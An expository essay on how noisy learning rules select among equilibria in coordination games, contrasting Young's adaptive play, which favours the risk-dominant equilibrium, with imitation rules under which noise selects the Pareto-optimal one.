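# Noise, early luck and the Pareto-optimal equilibrium: how learning settles coordination games

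## Coordination games and two kinds of learning process

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the others, and there is more than one way to match. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Game theory describes such a game by its players, their available actions, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination from which no player can gain by switching alone. Coordination games have at least two Nash equilibria. One may be worse for everyone than another, but it is still an equilibrium because a player who switches alone loses.

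Learning is one possible explanation for why players end up at one equilibrium rather than another. Players meet the same game many times, see how it turns out, and adjust. Most learning rules involve some chance, which can affect the outcome in two ways. It can keep moving players away from whatever they have settled on, so that in the long run their starting point stops mattering. Or it can determine which equilibrium they reach in the first few rounds and have little effect afterwards. In either case, the players may or may not reach the better equilibrium.

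### Game A and Game B

Game A is one of the simplest coordination games. Two players each choose action 1 or action 2. Both get 6 if both choose 1, both get 1 if both choose 2, and both get 0 if they choose differently. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) use these payoffs to try out a learning rule in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*.

Game B is a stag hunt, a game based on a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, and a passing hare tempts them away. Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs to the game in *The Stag Hunt*. Hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other hunter does, while hunting stag yields 4 if the other hunter joins in and 0 if not. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, where a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

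Each game has two equilibria in which the players choose the same action. In Game A, a player who switches alone drops to 0 from either the 6-6 or the 1-1 equilibrium. In Game B, a player who switches alone from stag to hare drops only from 4 to 3, while one who switches alone from hare to stag drops from 3 to 0. These losses determine how sure a player must be of the opponent's choice before taking a given action.

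In Game A, if the opponent chooses action 1 with probability q, the expected payoff is 6q for action 1 and 1 − q for action 2. The two are equal at q = 1/7, and above that action 1 is the best reply (the action with the highest expected payoff). In Game B, if the opponent hunts stag with probability q, the expected payoff is 4q for stag and 3 for hare, so stag is the best reply only when q is above 3/4.

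Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, give the general formula for this threshold:

(d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

Here a and b are a player's payoffs from choosing action 1 against actions 1 and 2, and c and d are the payoffs from choosing action 2 against them. So a player loses d − b by choosing 1 when the opponent chooses 2, and a − c by choosing 2 when the opponent chooses 1. These losses are 1 and 6 in Game A, and 3 and 1 in Game B.

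If both players randomise with exactly the threshold probability, neither can gain by changing, so each game has a third, mixed equilibrium. Its average payoff to each player is 6/7 in Game A, less than even the 1-1 equilibrium gives, and 3 in Game B, the same as playing hare. The equilibrium is fragile, because any small change in the opponent's probabilities makes one action strictly better. It matters mainly as the boundary between the probabilities that favour one action and those that favour the other.

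To see this, take the kind of population that Sandholm and Pauzner study, whose members meet in random pairs and from time to time switch to whatever does best against the current mix. Say there are 100 of them. In Game A, 20 players choosing action 1 are enough to bring over the other 80. In Game B, 70 stag hunters are too few, and they give up until everyone hunts hare. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning without noise leads to it. In this population, the basin of the better equilibrium covers about 6/7 of the possible mixes in Game A and about 1/4 of them in Game B. (Two players who each adjust their own probabilities start from a pair of numbers instead of one, and the exact boundary then depends on the learning rule.)

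### The better equilibrium and the safer one

In both games, one equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff than the other does. Game theorists call it payoff-dominant, and in games this small it is also natural to call it the Pareto-optimal equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to an opponent who chooses each action with probability one half, so it is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the opponent will do.

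| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal equilibrium | both choose 1 (6 each) | both hunt stag (4 each) |
| Average payoffs against a 50-50 opponent | action 1: 3; action 2: 0.5 | stag: 2; hare: 3 |
| Risk-dominant equilibrium | both choose 1 | both hunt hare (3 each) |
| Threshold for the better equilibrium's action | 1/7 | 3/4 |

In Game A the better equilibrium is also the safer one, but in Game B hunting stag is better and hunting hare is safer. Skyrms notes that a pessimist would hunt hare, as would a merely cautious player who thought the other hunter equally likely to choose stag or hare. Two rational hunters can still coordinate on stag, but they need some trust.

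Not every stag hunt has this conflict. Pangallo and colleagues mention one in which stag yields 2 or 0 and hare always yields 1, and they call hare risk-dominant. But if the other player is equally likely to choose either action, stag and hare both yield 1 on average, so that game is a tie, unlike Game B.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both criteria in 1988, thought that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi later adopted risk dominance as the relevant test instead. Researchers who study learning mostly avoid that argument by starting from a rule for adjusting behaviour and working out where it leads.

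But the distinction matters a great deal for interpreting results. Suppose a researcher simulates noisy learning in Game A and the players usually finish at 6-6. Nobody can tell from this whether noise selected the better equilibrium or the safer one, because in Game A they are the same. This ambiguity is a real concern because the best-known theorem in the area, which the economist H. Peyton Young published in 1993, is about risk dominance. Any general claim that noise selects the good equilibrium must also hold in Game B.

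### Ergodic and path-dependent processes

Learning that involves chance is a random process, and the simplest kind to analyse is a Markov chain. A Markov chain moves among a set of states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state.

Suppose a chain has two states, "good" and "bad", which stand for the two equilibria of a coordination game. In each round, the chain leaves the bad state with probability 0.01 and the good state with probability 0.001. An average stay therefore lasts 100 rounds in the bad state and 1,000 in the good state. Because the stays alternate, over a long run the chain spends an average of 1,000 out of every 1,100 rounds in the good state. Its long-run distribution is 10/11 in the good state and 1/11 in the bad state.

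The starting state does not affect these shares, and its effect on the current state fades. Each round, the gap between the probability of being in the good state and 10/11 is multiplied by 0.989 (1 − 0.01 − 0.001). After 100 rounds, a chain that started in the bad state has a 61% probability of being in the good state, compared with 94% for a chain that started in the good state. After 500 rounds, both probabilities are about 91%.

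A process is ergodic if the long-run share of time it spends in each state does not depend on where it starts. A Markov chain with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities is ergodic in this sense if it can get from any state to any other, however improbable the route.

The chain spends more time in the good state only because that state is harder to leave. The state's payoffs did not enter the calculation. If the two exit probabilities were swapped, the chain would be in the bad state 10/11 of the time. Ergodicity also does not imply that the chain will leave a state soon. Dividing both exit probabilities by 1,000 leaves the long-run shares unchanged, but a chain that starts in the bad state then stays there for 100,000 rounds on average. An observer watching for 100 rounds would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing it leave.

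A path-dependent process is one whose long-run outcome depends on its start or on early chance events. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, the economic historian Paul David defines path dependence similarly, as a property of non-ergodic random systems. *Path-Dependent vs. Ergodic Systems* illustrates the difference with a metal arm on a pin. Hung vertically, the arm swings to the same position from any start; laid on a flat surface, it stays where somebody puts it. This is a good illustration, but it leaves out noise, and an ergodic chain need not come to rest at all.

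People often use "path-dependent" more loosely, for any case where history matters. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes between these cases, calling a process outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on earlier periods, and equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution does. In early Stuart England, on Page's account, eligible men took turns in elected office. Who served next depended on who had already served, but in the long run each man held the seat about equally often. Similarly, the two-state chain's state tomorrow depends heavily on its state today, but its long-run shares do not depend on history.

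Page also distinguishes sensitivity to initial conditions, where a small change in the starting point leads a deterministic system to a different outcome, from early path dependence, where early random events change the odds of what happens later. Learning in games can show either. The 70 stag hunters above fail because of where they start. A pair of noisy learners with the same poor start might escape it through luck in the first few rounds.

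A further complication is that noise can fade. Suppose the two-state chain leaves the bad state in round t with probability 0.01/t², and the good state with probability 0.001/t². A switch is still possible in every round, and the bad state is still ten times easier to leave. But the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to only about 1.645, so the expected number of switches over the infinite future is below 0.017. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, events whose probabilities have a finite sum happen only finitely many times, so the chain eventually stops switching for good. If it starts in the bad state, the probability that it never leaves is 98.4%.

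If the exit probabilities fall more slowly, as 0.01/t and 0.001/t, their sums are infinite and the chain never stops switching. But a typical stay is much longer than all the time before it, so the share of time in each state never settles. If they fall more slowly still, the ergodic result holds again. Benaïm, Bravo and Faure (2026), in *On the Occupation Measure of Evolution Models with Vanishing Mutations*, prove for a broad class of models that shares of time converge to a long-run distribution, whatever the start, if the mistake rate falls slowly enough. For the two-state chain, their condition covers exit probabilities that fall like 1/t^A with A below 1/2, and the limit is again 10/11.

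Noise might fade because players experiment less as they gain experience, the case Benaïm and colleagues consider, or because the population grows. Dislodging an equilibrium requires a certain fraction of the population to err at the same time, which becomes less likely as the number of players rises. Sandholm and Pauzner show that even logarithmic growth, which is extremely slow, is enough to stop the switching for good. If the mistake rate is also close to zero, the population almost certainly stays with the equilibrium in whose basin it began.

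Robles (1998), in *Evolution with Changing Mutation Rates*, finds a related effect. When mistake rates decline to zero, the conditions for ergodic behaviour become more restrictive as the population gets larger. This is because a switch that takes k simultaneous mistakes, each with probability 1/t^A, has a probability of roughly 1/t^(Ak), and the sum of these probabilities over t is finite if k is large enough.

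### Where the randomness comes from

So we need to know how a learning rule's noise affects play late in the game, once the players have more or less agreed, and not only that the rule is noisy. That effect depends on where the noise comes from.

Some of the noise comes from mistakes. Myatt and Wallace (2002), in *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents*, describe two founding models from 1993, one by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and the other by Young. In both, agents choose best responses to the play they observe in the population, but in rare cases they make a mistake instead. If the probability of a mistake is constant, mistakes keep happening no matter how long everyone has been doing the same thing.

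Players may also see only a sample of past play. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) explains that in Young's model, each player looks at a random sample of the most recent rounds and best-responds to it. Suppose that the opponents in Game B hunted stag in six of the last eight rounds, and a player samples four of the eight. If three of the four were stag, the player is indifferent. Stag is strictly better only if all four were, and the chance of drawing such a sample is 15/70, about 21%. While the record is mixed, random sampling can therefore push play one way or the other.

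Once all eight rounds show the same thing, every sample is alike and sampling no longer adds randomness. This state, in which everyone plays one equilibrium and remembers only that equilibrium, is called a convention, and sampling alone can never break it. Bokrantz therefore describes adaptive play without mistakes as history-dependent, because more stag hunting in the opening rounds raises the chance of ending at stag. With mistakes added, the long-run outcome no longer depends on the opening rounds.

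A third source of randomness is mixed choice, in which a player assigns a probability to each action and draws one, so play is random even when nobody makes a mistake. Experience-weighted attraction (EWA), a learning rule that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho proposed in 1999, works this way. An EWA player keeps a running score for each action and chooses the action with the higher score more often.

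The noise from mixed choice is large at first and shrinks as the players settle, because a player who picks action 1 half the time produces surprises far more often than one who picks it 99 times in 100. Pangallo and colleagues point out a second damping effect in EWA. When a player is nearly certain to choose an action, the scores are large, so a single surprising round changes them relatively little.

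Pangallo and colleagues ask whether noise can help players reach the Pareto-optimal equilibrium, "as it does in the theory of stochastic stability", which Young's work helped to found. They find that it can under EWA, but only near the beginning. In their simulations of Game A, players who start close to the 1-1 equilibrium reach 6-6 only if chance favours them in the first stage. They conclude that EWA is path-dependent, whereas Young's learning rules are based on ergodic Markov chains.

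This contrast contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that rare mistakes in Young's models lead players to the equilibrium that is better for everyone, which depends on whether the models favour high payoffs or low risk. The second is that luck in the first rounds permanently decides where EWA players end up, which depends on whether the noise in EWA fades fast enough to stop players switching between equilibria.

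## Young's adaptive play: rare mistakes and the risk-dominant equilibrium

The claim that rare mistakes lead players to the better equilibrium traces back to adaptive play, a model Young set out in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). These mistakes favour the Pareto-optimal equilibrium in Game A but the other equilibrium in Game B.

### The rules

Adaptive play has three parameters: the memory m, the sample size s and the probability of a mistake ε. The players need not be the same two people every time. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, describes two populations, one for each role in the game, with one random member of each playing in any given round. A round goes like this:

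1. Each player looks back over the last m rounds and no further.
2. From those rounds, the player draws a random sample of s actions by people in the other role. The two players draw separately.
3. The player treats the sample as a forecast of what the opponent will do and chooses the best reply to it. If the two actions tie, the player picks either one at random.
4. With probability ε, the player ignores the sample and picks an action at random.

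The new round then enters the record and the oldest one drops out.

When s = 28, a player in Game A, where the threshold is 1/7, is indifferent after seeing four 1s and chooses 1 after seeing five. In Game B, where the threshold is 3/4, a player hunts hare after seeing 20 stags, is indifferent after seeing 21, and hunts stag after seeing 22.

Players in Young's model respond to past play without ever trying to influence future play. Young defends this assumption for large populations, where one person can rarely change how everyone else behaves, but grants that in a village or a small profession a single prominent person may be able to change the group's behavior.

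### Without mistakes, history decides

If ε = 0, a convention lasts forever once reached, but play does not always reach one. In the extreme case m = s = 1, each player copies the other role's last action. If one role played 1 and the other played 2 in the last round, they play 2 and 1 in the next, and they keep swapping forever.

Bokrantz gives an example that works for any memory length, in which two people meet and one must give way. If s = m and every remembered round was a failure, both players see the same record and face the same payoffs, so they make the same choice and fail again.

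Samples that cover only part of the memory break this symmetry. Young's general condition is s ≤ m/(L + 2), where L is the number of best-reply switches, made one player at a time, needed to reach a strict equilibrium (one where a player who switches alone loses) from the worst starting pair of actions. In Games A and B, a mismatched pair needs only one switch, so L is 1 and a sample of at most a third of the memory is enough.

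For these two games, even half the memory is enough. Suppose that players in both roles happen to draw the same s recent rounds for s rounds in a row. Each role then repeats a single action. If the two actions match, later players may happen to draw only the new rounds and keep repeating that action until it fills the whole memory. If role one has been repeating 1 and role two has been repeating 2, players in role one may draw the new rounds and switch to 2, while players in role two keep drawing the old rounds and stay at 2. As the old rounds expire, players in role two draw new ones in which role one chose 2, which gives them more reason to choose 2. Such a run of draws is improbable, but it can happen from any history, and it eventually happens with certainty.

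The early record affects which convention the players reach. The smallest case, with m = 2 and s = 1, can be solved exactly. Each player copies one of the other role's last two actions, chosen at random. If S is the number of players who chose 1 in the latest round and R is the number in the round before, the probability of ending at action 1 is (S + R/2)/3, because S + R/2 stays the same on average from round to round and ends at either 3 or 0. This probability is 2/3 if both players chose 2 and then both chose 1, and 1/3 if those two rounds came in the opposite order.

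### Counting mistakes

Once ε is above zero, every action is possible in every round, so any record of m rounds can follow any other within m rounds. The number of possible records is finite, so the process is ergodic. In Young's description, a society follows one norm for a long time, with some individual deviations, until a burst of changes replaces it with another.

Directly calculating the long-run share of time spent at each convention is infeasible, because a memory of 56 rounds allows 4^56 possible records, or about 5 × 10^33. But when ε is small, the shares depend mostly on how many mistakes it takes to get from one convention to another, which is much easier to work out.

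Suppose everyone in Game A is choosing action 2, and then four players in role two choose 1 by mistake. If a player in role one draws a sample containing all four mistakes, the two actions tie and the player may choose 1. Later players in role one can do the same while the four mistakes remain in memory. Players in role two then begin to see 1s in their own samples and switch too, so no further mistakes are necessary. Three mistakes would not have been enough, because 2 is the strict best reply to a sample with only three 1s.

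The smallest number of mistakes that can move play from one convention to another is the resistance of that move. These are the resistances with s = 28, counting a tie as enough:

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| From the inferior convention to the better one | 4 | 21 |
| From the better convention to the inferior one | 24 | 7 |
| Convention that mistakes favour | both choose 1 (6 each) | both hunt hare (3 each) |

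When ε is small, the probability of a move with resistance r is roughly proportional to ε^r. In Game B, the chain leaves hare at a rate proportional to ε^21 and stag at a rate proportional to ε^7, so the ratio of time at hare to time at stag grows like 1/ε^14. Halving an already small ε multiplies that ratio by about 16,000. In Game A, halving ε multiplies the ratio in favour of the 6-6 equilibrium by about a million. Rarer mistakes therefore make the long-run outcome more lopsided, but they also lengthen the wait for every switch.

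The payoffs matter here only through the threshold θ, the share of sampled plays above which the better equilibrium's action is the best reply. Reaching the better convention takes θs mistakes and leaving it takes (1 − θ)s, both rounded up. So mistakes favour the better convention when θ is below one half, which is exactly when it is risk-dominant.

If we raise the payoff in Game B to 5 for each of two stag hunters and leave hare at 3, θ is 3/5. Going from hare to stag then takes 17 mistakes and going back takes 12, so noise still selects hare, even though everyone would earn two-thirds more at stag. At a stag payoff of 6, each move takes 14 mistakes. Noise selects stag only when its payoff is above 6, more than twice the payoff for hare.

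The difference shows only if the sample is large enough. With s = 1, a single mistake can overturn either convention. Bokrantz describes a variant by Sjaak Hurkens in which players sample with replacement, so one mistake can appear many times in the same sample. A single mistake is then enough to leave either stag or hare even when samples are large, and both conventions keep a positive share of long-run time as mistakes become rare.

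### Time first, then noise

A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time that play spends in it does not shrink to zero as the probability of mistakes, ε, goes to zero. The number of rounds goes to infinity first, with ε fixed, and then ε goes to zero.

Reversing the order of the limits gives a different answer. Taking ε to zero first restores the model without mistakes, in which history determines the convention. If Game B starts at the stag convention and ε is one in a million, the probability of any mistake in 1,000 rounds is at most 0.2%, so stag almost certainly survives. For any fixed number of rounds, the probability that it survives goes to one as ε goes to zero. But if ε stays fixed while the number of rounds goes to infinity, the chain eventually leaves stag and afterwards spends nearly all its time at hare. If ε then goes to zero, the share of time at hare goes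 to 100%.

Stochastic stability describes play over a period long enough for even the rarer switches between equilibria to happen many times. If mistakes are very rare, people may never see play last that long.

The concept comes from Foster and Young's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990). Biologists already had the evolutionarily stable strategy, which a small group of mutants cannot invade once the whole population has adopted it. Foster and Young objected that this does not capture long-run stability when random shocks keep arriving. A population that repels any one small invasion may still give way to a rare accumulation of shocks, and some populations do so more easily than others. Their model, as Cabrales describes it, adds continual random disturbances to the replicator dynamics, under which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Young's 1993 paper extended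 the idea from natural selection to people who form expectations and choose best replies.

Population size can add a third limit. Sandholm's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a later survey with the same title, gives an example where the result depends on whether the population becomes large before or after the noise becomes small. Players in this game do better when they choose different actions, and in the only equilibrium two-thirds of the population chooses action 1. They imitate successful opponents and occasionally mutate, switching actions at random.

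With 100 agents and a mutation parameter of 0.1, the population stays near the equilibrium. With a parameter of one in ten million, it spends 83% of its time with everybody choosing action 1, which is not an equilibrium. Once everyone chooses the same action, there is no other action to imitate, so only a mutation can restart the process. Sandholm thinks the large-population limit is more likely to be the relevant one in economics, where mutations may not be especially rare. The two orders of limits agree for the noisy best-reply rules Sandholm studies in two-action games, which include the ones below.

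### Rooted trees and Young's theorem

Comparing two resistances is enough when there are only two conventions. With three or more, a society can also move from one convention to another through a third, and Young tracks these routes with trees.

In a graph of the conventions, each convention is a point and each move between conventions is an arrow labeled with its resistance. A tree rooted at a convention consists of one outgoing arrow from every other convention, chosen so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The resistance of the tree is the sum of its labels. The stochastic potential of a convention is the smallest resistance of any tree rooted there. Young's theorem is that if play without mistakes always ends at a convention, the stochastically stable conventions are those with the lowest stochastic potential.

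Trees come in because, in a finite Markov chain that can get from any state to any other, the long-run share of each state is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at that state. Each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. In the previous section's chain with a good and a bad state, the only tree rooted at the good state is the arrow from bad to good, with probability 0.01. The only tree rooted at the bad state is the reverse arrow, with probability 0.001, so the shares are 10 to 1, as before. In adaptive play, the probabilities are proportional to powers of ε, so multiplying them adds the exponents, which are the resistances. As ε goes to zero, the tree with the smallest total resistance outweighs all the others.

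In Games A and B, each tree has one arrow. The stochastic potentials in Game A are 4 for the better convention and 24 for the inferior one. In Game B, they are 21 for stag and 7 for hare.

Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, works through a case with three conventions. Men and women must agree on who owns property in a marriage. Under joint ownership, each gets 3. Under sole ownership by either sex, the owner gets 5 and the other gets 1. If a couple propose different arrangements, both get nothing. The model differs slightly from adaptive play because everyone sees the whole distribution of proposals from the last period, so resistances are shares of a population instead of numbers in a sample.

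Somebody who gets a under the current norm and would get b under another one is willing to try the new norm once a share a/(a + b) of the other side is proposing it. The resistance of a move is set by whichever side gives in first:

- From sole to joint ownership, the non-owner gives in at 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4.
- From joint to sole ownership, the prospective owner gives in at 3/(3 + 5) = 3/8.
- From sole ownership by one sex to sole ownership by the other, the non-owner gives in at 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6.

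The best tree rooted at joint ownership goes from one sole-ownership norm to the other and then to joint ownership, for a total of 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. The best tree rooted at either sole-ownership norm totals 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24. Joint ownership has the smaller total, so it is the stochastically stable norm. Young warns against taking such a simplified model too literally, but thinks the explanation is robust: a norm that leaves one side badly off is easy to dislodge, because that side needs little encouragement to try something else.

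*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) reviews Glenn Ellison's shortcut for larger problems. The radius of a convention is the number of mistakes needed to leave its basin of attraction, and its coradius is the number needed to reach it from the starting point that requires the most. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is the stochastically stable one. Joint ownership meets this condition, with a radius of 3/8 and a coradius of 1/4. So does hare in Game B, with a radius of 21 and a coradius of 7.

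### Populations that see everything, and mistakes that cost something

The model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob has no sampling or memory. Everyone in a population plays against everyone else, and in each period some players reconsider their action. Apart from rare mistakes, they choose the action that does better against the current mix of actions. As in adaptive play, the process without mistakes ends at a convention that depends on the starting mix, and adding mistakes makes it ergodic.

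The resistances follow from the same thresholds. In a population of 29, each player faces 28 opponents. A population of hare hunters switches if 21 players hunt stag by mistake, and a population of stag hunters switches if 7 hunt hare by mistake. For Game A the numbers are again 4 and 24. Weidenholzer explains that, in general, moving a population to the risk-dominant convention takes mistakes by less than half of its members, while moving it away takes mistakes by more than half. The number of mistakes needed grows with the population, so in a large population the long-run prediction may take far too long to come true.

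In both models, a mistake is equally likely whether it costs a lot or a little, and people may not be like that. Under logit choice, which Lawrence Blume introduced to this literature, costly mistakes are rarer. A player who expects payoff U(x) from action x chooses it with probability

e^(βU(x)) / Σ e^(βU(y))

where the sum runs over all the actions y. The choice sensitivity β measures how strongly payoff differences affect the choice. At β = 0 the player picks at random, and as β grows the player almost always picks the best reply. With β = 2, a player who expects the opponent to hunt stag for certain hunts hare by mistake 12% of the time, because this costs only 1. A player who expects hare makes the opposite mistake, which costs 3, only 0.25% of the time.

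In Game B, this hurts the better equilibrium. In the simplest version, two players revise their actions in random order, each making a logit response to the other's current action. A theorem in Young's 2015 review gives the exact long-run probabilities. For these games, each equilibrium has a weight of e^(βd), where d is the loss to a player who deviates from it alone, and each mismatched pair has a weight of 1.

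In Game B, a player who is the only one to leave an equilibrium loses 3 at hare and 1 at stag. With β = 1, the pair spends 81% of its time at hare and 11% at stag, and with β = 3 it spends 99.7% and 0.2%. In Game A, the losses are 6 at the 6-6 equilibrium and 1 at the 1-1 equilibrium, and a pair with β = 1 spends 98.8% of its time at the first and 0.7% at the second. These shares of time depend on the loss from leaving alone, and the payoffs at an equilibrium have no direct effect on them.

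In a large population, the loss from a mistake changes as more players switch. The first hunter to give up hare for stag loses 3, but the loss shrinks as more stag hunters appear and reaches zero when they make up 3/4 of the population. The total loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 3/4 × 3 = 9/8. For the switch from stag back to hare, it is ½ × 1/4 × 1 = 1/8. Hare is therefore nine times as hard to leave as stag under logit choice, compared with three times when all mistakes are equally likely. In Game A, the better convention is 36 times as hard to leave as the inferior one under logit choice, compared with six times when all mistakes are equally likely. The two triangles in each game have the same slope, so the one with the longer base has the larger area, and the equilibrium with the larger basin is selected under either rule.

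Sandholm proves this for a broad class of noisy best-reply rules. When agents meet in random pairs to play a two-action coordination game, a strictly risk-dominant equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one under every rule in the class. These rules include uniform mistakes, logit choice and probit choice, in which normally distributed shocks to payoffs cause the mistakes. Sandholm also calculates the long-run distributions for 100 agents in a stag hunt where stag pays 3 and hare pays 2. With uniform mistakes at a rate of 10%, nearly all the probability is on states in which at least 88 agents hunt hare. Under logit choice with β = 4, nearly all of it is on states in which 99 or 100 do.

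*Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) considers rules that lean towards one action, meaning that switching away from it is never easier than switching to it in the mirror-image situation. If all agents' rules lean towards hare, the hare convention is stochastically stable, even if their rules differ. A population in which some people make uniform mistakes and others choose by logit would therefore still settle on hare in Game B.

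The agreement depends on payoffs changing linearly with the population mix. Sandholm's counterexample is a stag hunt in which hare has a payoff of 2 and stag has a payoff of 7x², where x is the share of stag hunters, as if a successful hunt needed two partners instead of one. Stag is the best reply only when x is above 0.53, so hare has the slightly larger basin and uniform mistakes select it. But stag's advantage grows steeply above the threshold and reaches 5 when everyone hunts stag, whereas hare's advantage is never more than 2. Logit agents rarely make the high-loss mistakes needed to leave stag, so a population of 100 of them spends virtually all its time there.

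### More than two actions

With more than two actions, risk dominance and stochastic stability can select different equilibria, as Young noted in 1993. An action meets a stronger condition, ½-dominance, if it is the unique best reply whenever the opponent chooses it with probability at least one half, whatever the opponent does the rest of the time. Many games have no ½-dominant action, but when one exists, according to Weidenholzer, the convention of playing it is the long-run outcome in the Kandori–Mailath–Rob model.

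Adding an action that nobody would choose on purpose can change the result. Weidenholzer lists this among the main criticisms of the population model and credits it to Kim and Wong. Game B can illustrate it if we add a third action, "drum", which always gives a payoff of 1. Hare still gives 3 against everything, so it is strictly better than drum whatever the opponent does. Stag still gives 4 against stag and 0 against hare, but it gives 21 against drum.

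Nobody drums except by mistake, and the only conventions are still stag and hare. But a hare hunter who sees four drummers in a sample of 28 now expects 21 × 4/28 = 3 from hunting stag, which ties with hare. So the resistance from hare to stag falls from 21 to 4. The resistance from stag to hare remains 7, because drumming only makes stag look better. Stag is therefore now the stochastically stable convention.

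In a symmetric two-by-two coordination game, the long-run outcome under logit choice is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which Young says "need not be Pareto optimal". Pangallo and colleagues' reading of stochastic stability theory, that noise helps players reach the Pareto-optimal equilibrium, is correct for Game A but wrong as a general statement.

The reading probably persists because it is correct for an important class of games. In a pure coordination game, players who fail to match get nothing, whatever they chose. If matching on the first action gives each player a and matching on the second gives b, the threshold for the first action is b/(a + b), which is below one half whenever a is larger than b. The better equilibrium is therefore also the safer one. Young's 1996 paper extends this to any number of actions and players in its model of populations with occasional errors. Every equilibrium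 the process selects is efficient, meaning that no other equilibrium would give everyone more. Game B is outside this class because a hare hunter gets 3 even when the other player hunts the stag.

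## Rules under which noise selects the Pareto-optimal equilibrium

### What a best reply leaves out

A best reply depends only on the differences between the two actions' payoffs. In Game B, stag earns 1 more than hare against stag and 3 less against hare, so a pure coordination game with the same two differences would produce exactly the same play:

| Own action against opponent's action | Game B | Pure coordination game |
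|---|---|---|
| stag against stag | 4 | 1 |
| stag against hare | 0 | 0 |
| hare against stag | 3 | 0 |
| hare against hare | 3 | 3 |

The right-hand column comes from subtracting 3 from both payoffs a player can get when the opponent hunts stag. In that game, two hare hunters get 3 each and two stag hunters get only 1 each, so hare is the Pareto-optimal equilibrium. If noisy best replies select hare in this game, they must also select it in Game B, where it is the worse equilibrium.

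A bonus for having a cooperative opponent would not change which equilibrium noise selects. Suppose each player in Game B receives an extra 100 whenever the other one hunts stag. Two stag hunters now get 104 each, while two hare hunters still get 3 each. But no player can earn the bonus by changing their own action, so the threshold stays at 3/4 and mistakes still favour hare. The result is the same under logit choice, because the bonus raises the expected payoffs of both actions equally.

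Noise selects the Pareto-optimal equilibrium in both games only if players respond to how much they earn, as well as to how much they would gain by switching. They might copy people who earn more, keep searching until they earn enough, or give extra weight to high payoffs.

### Copying successful players

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, study a population whose members copy success. A round has four steps:

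1. An even number of players split into random pairs, and each pair plays the game once.
2. The players compare the average payoffs that the two actions earned in that round.
3. Those who revise switch to the action with the higher average.
4. With a small probability ε, a player takes the other action by mistake.

If one player in a population of 100 hare hunters in Game B hunts stag by mistake, they earn 0 and nobody copies them. But if two hunt stag in the same round and meet, each earns 4 while everyone else earns 3, and the whole population can switch to stag. Two given players meet with probability 1/99, which does not depend on ε, so the resistance of this move is 2.

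Returning to hare is much harder. Hare always earns 3, so stag hunters stay as long as they average more than that. The worst pairing for them matches every hare hunter with a stag hunter. With 20 hare hunters, 60 of the 80 stag hunters still hunt successfully, and the average is 3. With 21, it falls to 2.94. Leaving stag therefore takes 21 mistakes and a very unlucky pairing. Weidenholzer considers a variant in which players copy whoever earned the single highest payoff. Leaving stag then requires 50 of the 100 players to make mistakes, because somebody earns 4 as long as any two stag hunters meet.

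Robson and Vega-Redondo prove that in symmetric two-action coordination games, this process selects the Pareto-optimal equilibrium as ε goes to zero, whether or not it is risk-dominant. They also find that the population reaches it relatively fast. If each of the 100 hare hunters errs 1% of the time, exactly two err in about 18% of rounds, and those two meet in one of every 99 such rounds. The population therefore has a chance to move to the Pareto-optimal equilibrium about once every 535 rounds. The 21 simultaneous mistakes needed in adaptive play would take far longer to occur.

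The population cannot be too small, however. Among four players, a single hare hunter leaves three stag hunters with an average of 8/3, so one mistake is enough to end the stag convention, while two are necessary to start it. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, shows that the risk-dominant equilibrium wins whenever the number of players is below

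(2a − c − b) / (a − c)

where a and b are the payoffs of the better equilibrium's action against itself and against the other action, and c is the payoff of the other action against it. This limit is 5 in Game B. If two stag hunters earned only 3.1 each, it would be 32.

The result also depends on the luck of the pairings. Weidenholzer points out that players in the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob can also be seen as copying. In that model, however, everyone plays everyone else before anyone switches. If two of 100 players hunt stag, each meets the other once and hare hunters 98 times, for an average payoff of 4/99. Stag averages more than 3 only when at least 76 players hunt it, so 25 mistakes are enough to leave the stag convention. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021) describe this as a difference between frequent and sporadic interaction, with the same copying rules leading to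 the risk-dominant equilibrium when people play everyone each period and to the efficient one when they play a single random opponent.

Between these extremes, players might meet five random opponents before they revise. Two stag hunters among 100 would then have to meet each other at least four times out of five to average more than 3, which happens about once in 19 million tries. Since that probability is fixed, it stops mattering as ε goes to zero, and stag remains stochastically stable. But at any realistic mistake rate, such a low probability matters a great deal. Miękisz notes that the order of the limits also matters, because noise selects the risk-dominant equilibrium if the number of meetings goes to infinity before ε goes to zero.

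Population size can have the same effect if players revise one at a time. A lucky meeting between two stag hunters converts at most one other person before the next random pairing, so the luck has to last many rounds. In a large population, each action's average payoff also stays close to what it would earn against everyone. Miękisz proves that for a small fixed mistake rate, a large enough population spends nearly all its time with only a small share of players choosing the efficient action. When everyone revises at once, a single lucky pairing can convert the whole population, and the efficient equilibrium keeps its advantage as the population grows.

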